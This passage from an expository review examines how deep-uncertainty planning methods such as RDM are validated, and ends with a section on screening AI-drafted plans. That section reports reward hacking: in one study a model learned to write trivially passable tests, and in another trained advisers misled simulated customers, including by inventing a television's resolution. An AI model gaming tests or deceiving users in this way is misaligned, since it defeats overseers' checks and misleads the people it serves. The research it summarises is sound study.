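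To score the models, the researchers kept only the scenarios closest to what happened, and dropped the weeks after an unanticipated variant became dominant. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week. They then checked how often reality fell within the projected ranges, and penalized ranges for being too wide. For a single range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the result $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the standard penalty is

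$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\; y-u,\; 0)$$

and a lower score is better. A 95% range from 100 to 200 scores 100 if the result is 150, and 500 if it is 210. A range from 50 to 250 scores 200 both times. A modeller therefore can't get a good score just by making every range enormous. The hub's evaluators used a weighted combination of such penalties over ranges of different widths.

The hub's combined projections scored 46% better for cases than an assumption that cases would stay at their current level. Their 95% ranges contained about 79% of results, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. But forecasts made four weeks ahead, usually with newer data, did better overall. The projections also identified only 24% of the periods in which the disease was increasing, which is when hospitals most need a warning. An adaptive plan that relied on such projections for its triggers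 would often act late.

Choosing the closest scenarios afterwards tends to favour the projections, as Howerton and colleagues acknowledge. They expected projections from the most realistic scenarios to score best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. The combined projection was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. They suggest that rerunning the models with the vaccination rates and variants that actually occurred might be a better test. An evaluator could test an RDM analysis the same way, by running the utility's old model with the actual rainfall, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and checking whether the plan performs as it did in reality. Like a hindcast of an energy model, this would test the model, not the choice of plan.

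The evaluation doesn't cover the decisions officials made using the projections. In its fourteenth and fifteenth rounds, the hub compared futures with and without a wide booster campaign, and the results informed the decision to recommend one in September 2022. Officials needed to know the difference between those futures, and even a perfect projection of deaths with the campaign would not verify that difference.

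### What carries over to a plan made once

Researchers can learn from these fields because they share some features that a reservoir plan lacks.

| Field | Do similar decisions or forecasts recur? | Wait for a result | Do the conditions stay stable? | Can anyone measure the rival's result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournaments | Yes | Months | Mostly | Yes, everyone answers the same questions |
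| Portfolios | Yes | Days | Only partly | Yes, from public prices |
| Harvest rules | Yes | Years | Until something exceptional happens | Only in simulation |
| The drilling game | Yes | Minutes | Yes | Yes, exactly |
| COVID-19 scenarios | Yes | Weeks | No, because new variants appear | For projections, but not for policies |
| A reservoir plan | Rarely | Decades | No | No |

The rankings don't transfer to decisions made under deep uncertainty. An algorithm that performs best when its 120 geologies are the right ones may do worse than its rivals when they aren't, and a portfolio rule that works for similar, divisible assets is of little help in choosing between a dam and a recycling plant. Faster feedback also lets people correct a poor method, whereas a utility's planners may have retired before anyone knows how well their reservoir performed.

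The hub's record on assumptions is more useful, because RDM analysts also have to choose ranges. If each range had the same chance of holding as the hub's pairs, 14 in 19, and the ranges were independent, all seven in the rerun of the Turkish power plant appraisal would hold only about 12% of the time. RDM ranges are usually wider, which should help, but they also have to hold for decades instead of months. This is a reason to test plans well outside the ranges experts think reasonable, though it doesn't estimate how often plans fail, because a plan can still work when a quantity leaves its range.

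Some parts of a one-time, long-term plan also recur, such as demand forecasts. A utility that forecasts demand every five years makes six forecasts in thirty years, and fifty utilities make 300. Researchers could score these forecasts, with a penalty for wide ranges, and compare them with a simple baseline, such as the assumption that demand will stay constant. Because droughts and recessions affect many utilities at once, the 300 forecasts would provide less evidence than 300 independent ones. Still, if they regularly failed to beat the baseline, utilities would have good reason not to use them to decide how large a dam should be. That would strengthen the case for a plan that depends less on forecasts, but it wouldn't show that RDM is the best way to find one.

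## Experiments with decision makers and surveys of practitioners

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign planning tools to participants, which utilities don't do when they make real plans. These experiments are the closest planning research has come to a clinical trial. If enough people work on the same problem, a clear difference between the groups' choices is probably due to the tool.

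Experiments with decision makers are rare. Andrew Parker, a behavioural scientist at RAND, gave three reasons in a talk described in *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023): few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive, and the decisions are hard to reproduce in an experiment. Most other evidence from users comes from workshops and questionnaires, where people say what they think of a method.

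### A fishery with scenarios or forecasts

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked participants to recommend how to manage a fishery to serve several goals under great uncertainty. Parker, a co-author, described the set-up in his talk. Participants used a computer dashboard and could combine policies in 79 ways. The researchers had identified 18 combinations with relatively high expected value, 5 of which were also robust, meaning they performed well over a wide range of futures. They randomly assigned each participant a display that presented the future either as a set of scenarios without probabilities or as forecasts with probabilities.

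Both groups explored the options in much the same way and found policies of high expected value equally often. But those with the scenario display chose robust policies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to worst-case futures. Only the group with the forecast display saw probabilities, which didn't appear to help them. They were also more likely to agree that they tended to picture a single future and plan for it.

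In the fishery experiment, scenario users chose more robust policies without choosing fewer high-value ones. This is stronger evidence for deep-uncertainty methods than any questionnaire, because the researchers measured what people chose rather than how much they liked the tool. The result is also more favorable than that of the lake study, where searching for robust policies led to much lower performance in the reference future.

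"Significantly" means that the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance alone, even if it is small. With 100 people in each group, an increase from 30% to 44% choosing a robust policy would be statistically significant. With 1,000 in each group, an increase from 30% to 34.2% would also be significant, but it would matter much less to a fishery board.

The result also depends on the fishery. Parker said that participants found they could guard against unlikely but frightening futures "for not that much extra cost". This was partly by design. The Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, proposed a model in which one adaptive strategy would satisfy the participants' conflicting goals over a wide range of assumptions. Paying attention to the worst case helps when protection is cheap, but it can also lead people to buy protection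 that costs more than it is worth. Repeating the experiment with a fishery where the robust policies were not worth their cost would show whether scenario users can tell the difference.

The researchers originally set out to test a more ambitious hypothesis, that scenarios help people design new options. According to the project description, participants would start without the successful adaptive strategy among their options, and the main measure would be how often they discovered it. The published result is about which policies people chose from a large set. It supports the claim that scenarios change choices, but it doesn't show that they make planners more inventive. Parker's account of how participants explored the policies is not quite consistent. In the talk he said that the two groups explored similarly, but he later told a questioner that scenario users were more likely to explore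 the region where the robust policies lay.

### Displays and methods

Gong and colleagues compared two displays rather than two planning methods. The forecast users may have chosen less robust policies because probabilities are hard to read. Durbach and Stewart (2011), in *An experimental study of the effect of uncertainty representation on decision making*, found that the way they presented uncertainty strongly influenced what people chose. Probability distributions seemed to overload people and led to relatively poor choices. If the same thing happened in the fishery experiment, a forecaster could fix it by clearly marking the worst cases on the forecast display, without adopting RDM.

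Scenarios can also make decisions worse. In an experiment on product demand, some participants saw only past sales, and others also saw a best-case and a worst-case scenario. The second group forecast demand less accurately and so set production levels further from the optimum. They tended to focus on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discount the other. The task had a right answer that depended on a good forecast, so scenarios were less useful there than in managing a fishery whose sustainable yield is in dispute.

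Another fishery experiment, *Do numerical simulation and optimization results improve management?*, measured how well 64 students set quotas for two species in a virtual Barents Sea, with or without decision tools. One tool was an optimization model, and the other consisted of simulation models like those biologists use for forecasts. Advice from either tool improved management, and advice from both improved it more. Since forecasts can also help people, showing that planners do better with RDM than with no tool would not show that RDM is better than forecasting.

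### Scenarios that people can use

RDM analysts call the search for a plan's failure conditions scenario discovery. Their software can set a separate limit on each uncertain quantity, or it can combine several quantities into one. The rerun of the Turkish power plant appraisal contains a combined condition: rehabilitation usually cost more than gas when the price of lignite, *L*, and the price of gas, *G*, satisfied

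$$L > 0.045\,G$$

On a graph of the two prices, this is a slanted line. Separate limits on lignite and gas prices can only approximate it, but analysts can get such lines by rotating the axes before the search.

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, ran two experiments on whether people want quantities combined by rotation. Users preferred the greater accuracy and simplicity that rotation made possible, but mainly when the quantities were similar in kind, such as two fuel prices. A weighted sum of the lignite price and the construction time might fit the failures even better, but few people could say what it meant. Parker recalled in his talk that the participants, members of the public, responded well to simple contrasts such as wetter or drier. He suggested accepting a slightly worse fit for the sake of clarity.

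The researchers also interviewed experts, who found scenarios from traditional qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for deciding what to study. They thought the computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and making choices. Neither the experiments nor the interviews measured whether anyone chose a better plan.

The wording analysts use to ask for ranges can also affect the answers. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which people assigned extreme values to the forces behind a set of scenarios. The instructions asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values. People gave about the same values for "plausible" as for "probable", and more extreme ones for "surprising".

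Some analysts build an ensemble from plausible ranges because they don't want to restrict it to probable ones. If their experts treat "plausible" and "probable" alike, the ensemble will be narrower than the analysts think, and a robustness score will look better than it should. The experiment measured only the values people gave, so it doesn't show that asking for surprising values leads to better plans. Wider ranges could also lead planners to spend too much on remote dangers.

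### The Inland Empire workshops

RAND's work with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency included four workshops, according to the website Uncertain Futures, which summarizes a 2008 report by Groves, Lempert and colleagues. In the first three, participants designed the simulation model for testing the agency's plans. The fourth was meant to show decision makers how much climate change could threaten the current plan, compared with the alternatives, and to look for ways to reduce the danger.

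The agency had used a standard probability analysis to design its 2005 plan, aiming to keep the chance of a water shortage below 7% over 25 years. RAND's analysts showed the managers charts that plotted each simulated future by the cost of supplying water and the cost of shortages. A line separated acceptable total costs from unacceptable ones. Other charts showed how many futures had unacceptable costs under the current plan and under each alternative. The managers could see how much each alternative would help and which bad futures would remain.

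The analysts identified two kinds of bad future. In one, customers ran short of water because the climate was dry, storms were sudden and heavy, and little water was recycled. In the other, the climate was wet and recycling succeeded, so the agency had paid for more supply than it needed. Water managers can easily overlook the second kind because they hear far more complaints about shortages than about spare capacity.

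The agency later chose an adaptive plan, so the work may well have changed its managers' minds. But there was no comparison with a similar agency that planned without the workshops. The managers might have revised their plan anyway, because concern about climate change was growing in California at the time.

Changes of opinion are also hard to interpret when a workshop is meant to raise awareness. Managers who leave more worried have responded as the organizers hoped, but they may have been worried enough already. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can say how worried they should have been. Testing whether managers can name the conditions in which their plan fails would be more informative, because that question has a correct answer within the model.

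The participants probably understood the model better, and had more reason to trust it, because they helped design it. They could also correct analysts who misunderstood how the agency worked. But after spending three workshops on the model, they were no longer independent judges of it.

### Speed limiters in Dutch cars

Van der Pas, Kwakkel and Van Wee (2012), in *Evaluating Adaptive Policymaking using expert opinions*, had experts use adaptive policymaking, a deep-uncertainty method, to develop adaptive plans for intelligent speed adaptation, and then judge the method. Intelligent speed adaptation is a technology that warns drivers who exceed the speed limit, makes the accelerator harder to press, or prevents speeding. Van der Pas (2011), in *Clearing the Road for ISA Implementation?*, the doctoral thesis behind the article, cites an estimate that the technology could cut road deaths by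 up to 59%. But nobody knew whether drivers would accept it or who would be liable if it malfunctioned.

The Dutch government already had a plan to match each type of driver with a suitable speed-control device, from one that simply warns those who usually obey the limit to one that restricts habitual speeders. At a workshop, policymakers, technical experts and representatives of interest groups turned this into an adaptive plan. They looked for ways the plan could fail and opportunities it might miss, and proposed actions for each. They typed their ideas anonymously into laptops so that nobody could dominate the discussion. The room had 20 laptops, so the group was small. The participants received an online questionnaire immediately afterwards.

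The experts said adaptive policymaking raised the chances of reaching the policy's goals and made better use of the information analysts gather. They also said adaptive policies might be hard to implement for institutional reasons.

The second judgment is more credible because policymakers know from experience what their institutions will tolerate, and the researchers had no reason to hope for that answer. The participants had much less basis for the first judgment, since nobody had yet carried out either version of the policy.

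The adaptive version also had an advantage in the comparison, because it started from the government's plan and added a day's work by a room full of experts looking for weaknesses. Almost any plan should improve under those conditions. To separate the effect of the method from that of the extra work, the researchers would have needed a second group to spend the same time improving the plan in an ordinary way. The anonymous brainstorming may also have helped, and a forecast-based planner could use that too.

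Van der Pas based some of the criteria on claims by the method's developers, including that it allows for learning and lets policymakers deal with changes they can't foresee. It is fair to check a method against its developers' claims, but people who have just written triggers into a plan are unlikely to deny that it can respond to change. The criteria also covered costs, drawbacks and barriers, so the experts could criticize the method too.

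In another doctoral thesis, Ram (2012) combined scenarios with multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores options against several goals, and proposed choosing among the options by regret, expressed as an equivalent cost. The main benefits appeared to be less effort in obtaining people's judgments and more robust options. But Ram warns that effective use depends on how accurate the decision makers want to be and on their attitude to risk. Saving effort is a real benefit even if the final choice is no better, because senior officials have little time. Whether the options are more robust depends on how the analyst defines robustness, as it did in the simulated comparisons.

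### Reviews of practice

Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) say in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that uptake of these methods is still limited, though one might expect wide use if planners found them clearly better. The researchers attribute the limited uptake partly to the lack of a catalogue of tools and guidance, and set out to provide one. In 2024 they sent a survey to the mailing list of the field's professional society, which has more than 1,400 members, and received 33 entries, so at most about one member in 42 replied. The final catalogue, which includes the researchers' own suggestions, contains 28 guides and similar resources and 16 software tools.

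None of the 16 tools in the catalogue needs advanced programming skills. Three are free, open-source programs that each support every main step of an analysis, and the oldest of these dates from about 2015, so a lack of software can't fully explain low uptake. Detailed guidance is scarcer, since most of the resources are introductions and only a few explain in depth how to carry out a particular method.

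Nineteen of the 28 resources cover Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a method that maps out sequences of actions and the points at which each will stop working, while only nine cover Robust Decision Making (RDM). Schlumberger and colleagues acknowledge that the list depends on what they and a few respondents happened to know, so these counts may not reflect how often planners use each method. The questionnaire covered each tool's purpose, users and availability, but not whether it had improved anyone's decision.

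The survey also couldn't show why most planners don't use the methods, because people who have never heard of them don't join the society's mailing list. Finding out would require sampling agencies regardless of how they plan, including some that considered RDM and rejected it. According to *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on software for exploring simulated populations, adoption is also limited because what the tools can do often doesn't match how experts reason in practice. In 2011, Van der Pas wrote that adaptive policymaking had seen little practical use and that researchers rather than policymakers had produced nearly all the examples.

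Bonjean Stanton and Roelich (2021), in *Decision making under deep uncertainties*, looked for obstacles in 37 published case studies on water, energy, transport and other infrastructure. Their 26 searches had returned 2,053 documents, including duplicates. They concluded that the methods are effective at developing plans for a range of deep uncertainties. But the case studies contained little about how organizations work and how individuals decide, and only some covered laws, politics and other institutional conditions.

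In the reservoir example, an analyst might recommend triggers without noticing that the utility's budget rules forbid it to set money aside for a dam it may never build. The adaptive plan would then be unusable, even if it had the lowest regret in every simulation. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich suggest studying this context before applying a method, and developing a classification of decisions to help planners choose a suitable approach.

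Like other collections of published cases, the 37 probably leave out agencies that gave up halfway. A case can also show that analysts produced a plan without showing that the plan was good. The finding about context is more reliable, because a reader can see whether a case study discusses budgets and staff, though the analysts may have considered these without writing about them.

*Evaluating deep uncertainty tools for complex decision problems* (2025), from Lincoln University in New Zealand, assesses a set of methods on a stylized case. It concerns decisions in which several uncertain conditions interact and actions may strengthen or undermine one another. For example, water recycling might make a reservoir unnecessary in one future, while in another the two might be useful only together. The paper proposes two criteria for handling such problems and adds complexity to an existing classification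 of methods. This could help a planner avoid a method that can't represent the problem, but the paper doesn't test how people use the methods. A method that can represent every interaction may also need more data and staff time than a small utility has.

### How far to trust users' judgments

The studies of users differ in what counts as success and in what they compare the method with.

| Study | What counts as success | Comparison | Did developers of the approach take part? |
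|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Choosing a robust policy | Forecast display, assigned at random | Yes |
| Parker and colleagues | Preference, ease of understanding and perceived usefulness | Other kinds of scenario | Yes |
| Inland Empire workshops | The agency's later choice of plan | None | Yes |
| van der Pas and colleagues | Experts' expectations | The government's existing plan | Yes |

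Developers have good reasons to run the first studies of a method, since they know it best and few others will pay for the work. Their involvement matters less in a randomized experiment, because they can't put the more receptive people in one group. But they still choose the task and define success, and in the fishery experiment both choices suited a method that looks for robust policies. In workshops, developers also often lead the discussion, and participants may rate the method kindly out of politeness to people who have just spent a day helping them.

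Survey ratings can mislead even if every respondent is honest. Suppose 200 planners try a method and it helps half of them. If 30% of those it helped answer a survey, but only 10% of the others do, there will be 30 favourable replies and 10 unfavourable ones, and the researchers will report that the method helped 75% of users. A larger survey with the same response rates would reduce the random error but not this bias.

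Small workshops give imprecise estimates of what experts think of a method. If 15 of 20 participants approved of a method, the 95% confidence interval for the approval rate among similar experts would run from about 51% to 91%. The real uncertainty is greater because the participants have the same facilitator and spend the day talking to each other, so their opinions aren't independent.

Users can also sincerely like a method that doesn't improve their choices. Listing a plan's weaknesses feels productive, and charts of hundreds of futures look thorough. A board might become more confident in a plan it would have chosen anyway. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking outside experts to compare the plans without telling them which method produced each one. These experts would have no work of their own to defend, though they would still be judging plans on paper.

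### Understanding and agreement as benefits

Some advocates would reply that helping people understand a problem and agree on a plan is valuable in itself. Lempert (2016), in *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*, says the goal of decision support is better decisions, but lists salience, legitimacy and credibility as the criteria for the analysis. Users' opinions are direct evidence of whether an analysis meets those criteria, because an analysis they find irrelevant or unfair has failed.

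A plan that is more likely to be approved can be worth more than one that would save more money. Suppose one reservoir plan would save a region 100 million dollars but has only a 50% chance of winning the parties' approval, while another would save 70 million and has a 90% chance. If no agreement means no savings, the first is worth 50 million on average and the second 63 million. A method that steers the parties towards the second plan therefore benefits them, even though an engineer would prefer the first.

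These methods could also plausibly help opponents agree. Parker argues that people find scenarios less threatening when analysts present them as possibilities rather than predictions, so they may consider futures they would reject as forecasts. Lempert describes a planning director at Metropolitan who was asked in public whether he trusted the climate models. He replied that he didn't necessarily trust them, but did trust the agency's contingency plans. People who disagree about climate models could still support such a plan.

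But agreement is also a result that has to be measured, and there is little evidence that these methods promote it. Parker explained that he used "may" and "could" so often because researchers have hardly studied these effects in scenario planning. On the Colorado River, hundreds of people explored strategies with the Bureau of Reclamation's website, and the states still failed to agree. To show that a method promotes agreement, researchers would have to compare similar disputes with and without it and check whether the parties kept their agreements.

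People can also agree on a bad plan. Parker warned that overconfidence can get worse in groups, and that people brainstorming together often produce fewer ideas than the same people working alone. A workshop could therefore end in agreement partly because nobody thought of the best option. He suggested that participants first list ideas separately, much as the Dutch experts did on their laptops.

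Participants' feeling of understanding is also an unreliable measure. Parker gave the example of a future that is both hot and heavily urbanized, which people may judge more likely than a hot future alone because the added detail makes it easier to imagine. But the combination can't be more likely than heat alone. If a hot future has a 40% chance and an urbanized one 50%, the chance of both is at most 40%, and it is 20% if the two are independent. Participants could leave a workshop with a vivid picture of the future and rate the workshop highly for clarity, yet hold less accurate beliefs than before.

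The strongest version of the reply is that people who will pay for a reservoir, or lose their land to it, arguably have a right to understand the decision and be heard. A process that respects this right is better in that respect, even if it leads to the same reservoir. This is a good reason to involve them, but it applies equally to forecast-based planners, who can also hold workshops and explain their assumptions.

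## What the missing validation means for robustness screening of AI plans

AI systems can now draft long plans quickly, so somebody has to decide which to trust. Drexler proposes an "open agency" for large jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. AI models draft varied plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps with limits on time and money. People set the goals and keep revising the plan. Drexler suggests rejecting poorly explained plans.

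He doesn't say how the critics should test a plan. Robustness screening is one possibility, and some advocates of deep-uncertainty methods also want policymakers to use them for decisions about AI. For the reservoir, one AI system would draft the plan, separate evaluators would run it through an ensemble of futures, and the utility's board would read the results and decide. The board would then rely on methods whose effect on real outcomes nobody has measured.

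### Rejecting a plan and accepting one

Suppose the evaluators reject the plan because customers run short of water if imports fall by 30% and the dam takes more than eight years to build. An engineer can rerun that future, trace the shortage through the model month by month, and check whether the plan or a programming error caused it. A hydrologist can judge whether imports could fall that far. Neither needs to know how earlier plans turned out, because one credible future in which the plan fails is enough to reject it.

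If the evaluators accept the plan because it did acceptably in 97% of futures, their decision rests on a figure that depends on which futures the ensemble includes and on what they counted as acceptable. To judge how much confidence that figure justifies, the board would need to know how often earlier plans with the same score turned out well, and nobody has collected those results.

Some rejections are no better supported than passes. If a plan scores 88% and the cut-off is 90%, the rejection depends on the ensemble just as much as a pass would. Every plan also fails in some conceivable future, so a board that rejects plans for any failure will have no reservoir in a drought. A good rejection identifies a failure that could plausibly happen and that another plan would avoid at a reasonable price.

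The larger the share of flawed plans the screen catches, the more a pass should reassure the board. Suppose one in five AI drafts has a serious flaw, and the screen passes 90% of the sound ones.

| Share of flawed plans the screen catches | Chance that a plan that passes is flawed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 30% | 16% |

Nobody knows which row describes a real screen. Researchers could plant flaws in good plans and count how many the evaluators find. This would be worth doing, but it would measure detection only for the kinds of flaw the researchers had thought of.

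AI planners also make it easy to keep submitting drafts until one passes. If each flawed draft has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 will pass. A consultancy is unlikely to write 50 reservoir plans, but an AI system easily could. The board therefore needs to know how many drafts failed before this one passed.

### Two copies of the same planner

RAND's researchers wanted a competing parallel plan in 1993, and AI planners make one possible in any task that can be reset, such as a strategy game, a software project or a simulated company. Researchers save the task at its starting point and start two copies of the same AI model from there. They tell one to follow Robust Decision Making (RDM) and the other to plan from its best forecast. Both copies get the same information and computing budget. When they finish, the researchers compare the results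 on a measure they chose beforehand, then reset the task, change the conditions and repeat.

This comes close to observing both of Holland's quantities for one unit, since the same planner faces the same situation under each method. AI output varies by chance, so the researchers would also need pairs of copies that follow the same method, to see how much their results differ. Another copy could spend the same effort looking for weaknesses in its plan without using RDM, a comparison the Dutch workshop on speed limiters lacked.

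A robust plan can be worthwhile even if it loses nine comparisons in ten, so counting wins would be a mistake. A plan that loses a premium of 1 unit in 90% of comparisons and saves 30 units in the other 10% has an average gain of 2.1 units, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Researchers would need about 150 independent paired comparisons to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that gain. No utility could wait for that many, but copies of an AI planner could complete short tasks in parallel.

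The tasks have to be short. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A thirty-year plan covers about 60,000 working hours. Writing a plan takes much less time than carrying it out, so the comparison is loose, but a trial that stops after two days of work can't show whether a planner's triggers still make sense in year twenty.

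Longer time horizons would help only partly. Even if an AI system could manage a reservoir for thirty years, researchers would have to either wait thirty years for the results or simulate the rainfall, and if they simulated it, they would be writing the futures themselves. Running trials in games and software built by outsiders would avoid some of that circularity. The researchers could also run the comparison on tasks of one, four and sixteen hours. If RDM's advantage grew steadily with task length, that would be some reason to expect it in longer plans, but if it shrank, advocates would have to explain why it should return over decades.

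Even a clear result would apply first to AI planners. An AI copy instructed to follow robust decision making (RDM) may do so more faithfully than a committee would, and it won't face lawsuits from airlines when a trigger requires cutting flights.

### Backtests with models that stop at a date

Researchers can also backtest AI planners by giving a model only the information people had at some past date, asking it for a plan or forecast, and comparing the answer with what happened next. For a reservoir decision from 1995, for example, one copy of the model would plan using RDM and another using a forecast, both without information about the drought that followed. This would solve the hindsight problem that human analysts have with such cases, provided the model has no information from after the decision.

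*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that later knowledge can enter a retrospective test in several ways, including through the choice of questions. Suppose a model is asked a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. If the model knows it is being scored in 2025, it can tell that the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a yes could not yet have been confirmed. In one published set of forecasting questions, at least 3.8% revealed their answers because they had resolved early, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason. An analyst who picks a reservoir decision as a test case because a famous drought followed it gives the same kind of hint.

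Search engines can also leak later knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, probably because the ranking reflected what people learned later. Models' stated cut-off dates aren't reliable either. One version of GPT-4o denied knowing about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023, but gave its date when the researchers told it that its knowledge ran to that month. They couldn't rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

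*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a language model to ignore later information doesn't work, because models can't reliably date their own knowledge. The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events before its training cut-off than on events after it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their cut-offs. Four of the five failed, although none could have memorized an answer. A model has more information about the period just before its cut-off, and that information then goes out of date, which produces the same drop in performance as a leak.

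Zhang and Stadie also calculate how much a leak improves a score. Suppose $b$ is the squared error of an honest forecast, and the leak moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the true answer. The squared error then falls by

$$b\,w(2-w)$$

so a model that moves halfway gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer outright. The benefit is largest when $b$ is large, meaning that the outcome was a surprise, and when the training text covered the event well. Great droughts, pandemics and price shocks fit that description, and they are also the events on which robust and forecast-based plans differ most.

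A much smaller leak can change a plan. If an honest forecaster gives the bad future a 2% chance, the leaner plan is better, because the robust plan breaks even at 1 in 31, or about 3.2%. If the bad future did happen, a leak that moves the forecast 1.3% of the way from 2% to 100% is enough to favor the robust plan. The leak also doesn't cancel out when two copies of one model follow different methods. It would improve the forecasting copy's forecast and might help the RDM copy choose a better signpost, and nobody knows which copy would gain more.

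Some researchers avoid the problem by training models only on text from before a set date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models with yearly cut-offs and checks them by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. For the model that stops in 2020, perplexity rises steadily on later text, as it should if no later text leaked into its training data. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, say that such models give a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy, because any skill they show can't come from a leak.

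Later knowledge is hard to keep out of these models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931, but it can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such details can come from misdated documents, or from introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. The model is also weaker on average than an identical one trained on modern web text, even after they excluded questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. Poor scans of old pages probably explain part of the gap. A backtest with such a model would compare the two methods as used by a rather poor planner.

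Leaks don't always matter much. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found that they had only a modest effect when models predicted stock returns from news, and that the effect depends on the model and the application. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leak, at the cut-offs they tested, in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. They conclude that researchers can keep using backtests if they have one sound reference, such as a reliably dated cut-off or a second model known to be clean.

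Even if the model had not been trained on anything from after the decision, the analyst would still have to estimate what the rejected reservoir would have cost. We can therefore learn more from backtests about how well AI systems forecast than about which planning method they should follow.

### A reported 98% reduction in regret

*YUKTI* (Mishra, 2026) tests something close to robustness screening of AI-written plans. A language model first turns a written description of a decision into goals, options and uncertain quantities. Ordinary optimization software then finds candidate plans and picks one that remains sensible when it varies the assumptions.

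The main test concerned ways to increase bowel cancer screening. Separate medical trials had found that mailing test kits raised the share of people screened by about 15 percentage points, patient navigators by about 10, and text reminders by about 8. The planning model assumed that these effects add up, but in the simulated "true" world each measure did less when combined with others. Mishra compared three plans in 800 versions of that world, scoring regret in his own units of value.

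| Plan | Average regret | Average regret in the worst tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures in full | 1.091 | 1.471 |
| Compromise between goals, with no test of robustness | 0.407 | 0.627 |
| Robust plan, using one measure | 0.021 | 0.114 |

The robust plan's regret was 98% lower than the first plan's. Mishra stresses that the software never saw the true world. But in about half of its simulated draws, the robust search included diminishing returns from combining measures, the same kind of error that the true world then contained. It also chose the plan with the best results in the worst quarter of draws. A search set up this way will avoid combining measures, which was an advantage in this true world.

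The test does show that a planner who suspects the right kind of mistake can avoid most of the loss it would cause. A harder test would use a world with an error that the search didn't cover. If the three effects had added up, the full plan would have raised screening by 33 percentage points and the best single measure by only 15. If reminders had made people more likely to use the mailed kits, the single measure would have looked even worse by comparison. Mishra accepts that the size of the gap depends on how strongly the measures interfere with each other, but he expects its direction to hold. The direction could reverse, though, if the measures helped each other.

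He also used records of 41,188 telemarketing calls by a Portuguese bank. The task was to choose a type of phone line and a number of calls for each group of customers. When he split the records at random, the robust rule led to sales in 15.2% of calls, compared with 14.6% for a rule based on point estimates and 11.4% for the bank's actual practice. When he fitted the rules to earlier calls and tested them on later ones, the robust rule reached 21.4%, compared with 24.7% for the bank's actual practice. The overall success rate had roughly tripled in between, and the bank's staff may have adjusted as conditions changed, which the fixed rule couldn't do. The second split is closer to real planning, because a utility planning for the next thirty years has only past data to work from.

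A third test simulated the marketing of a cancer drug, where privacy and medical-review rules allowed only 312 of 1,296 possible actions. The naive optimum broke those rules, and its rejection is trustworthy because anyone can check it against them. But when Mishra restricted the naive plan to lawful actions, it increased new prescriptions by 15%, against 12% for the robust plan. In a bad case, the fifth percentile, its revenue was 1.7 million euros above the reference level, while the robust plan's was 0.3 million below. Mishra credits the robust plan with removing a large downside in the naive one, but the paper's table shows no such downside for the lawful version.

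The most useful result for long-range plans is a failure Mishra reports in his own software, which scores a plan stage by stage. He built a case in which an early action changes how well later actions work, as a new reservoir might if it attracts housing that uses up its water. When these links were strong, the combined stage scores rated a plan about 96% robust, and a board that saw only that figure would have accepted the plan, even though the chance that it was the best sequence of actions was close to zero.

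### Foresight and simulated hindsight

Developers may also train AI planners on evaluators' verdicts, and the planners will then learn to produce whatever the evaluators approve. A system rewarded for results, as in reinforcement learning, can find ways to score well that its designers never wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains a system one step at a time. An overseer rewards each step for how useful it looks for the future, and later outcomes don't affect the reward. Training therefore doesn't encourage long strategies that succeed only in ways the overseer doesn't understand. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its software did better on high-quality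 tests that the researchers had held back.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, see a danger in relying on evaluators' foresight, because an AI system can influence what they expect. They trained small Llama models to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. When customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their choices fell. In one case the adviser claimed that two televisions had a resolution that neither had. When a larger model instead simulated the purchase and its result before the customer gave a rating, both satisfaction and the real value of the choices rose.

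MONA excludes from training any results that the system itself could have manipulated over several steps, while the hindsight method adds results from a separate simulation, which the adviser can't change by sounding persuasive. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the adviser no reason to mislead people. That seems right, but a planner could still learn to favour plans that score well because of the simulator's errors. A simulator that gets the price of one television wrong does limited harm, but one that understates long droughts would bias every reservoir plan in the same direction.

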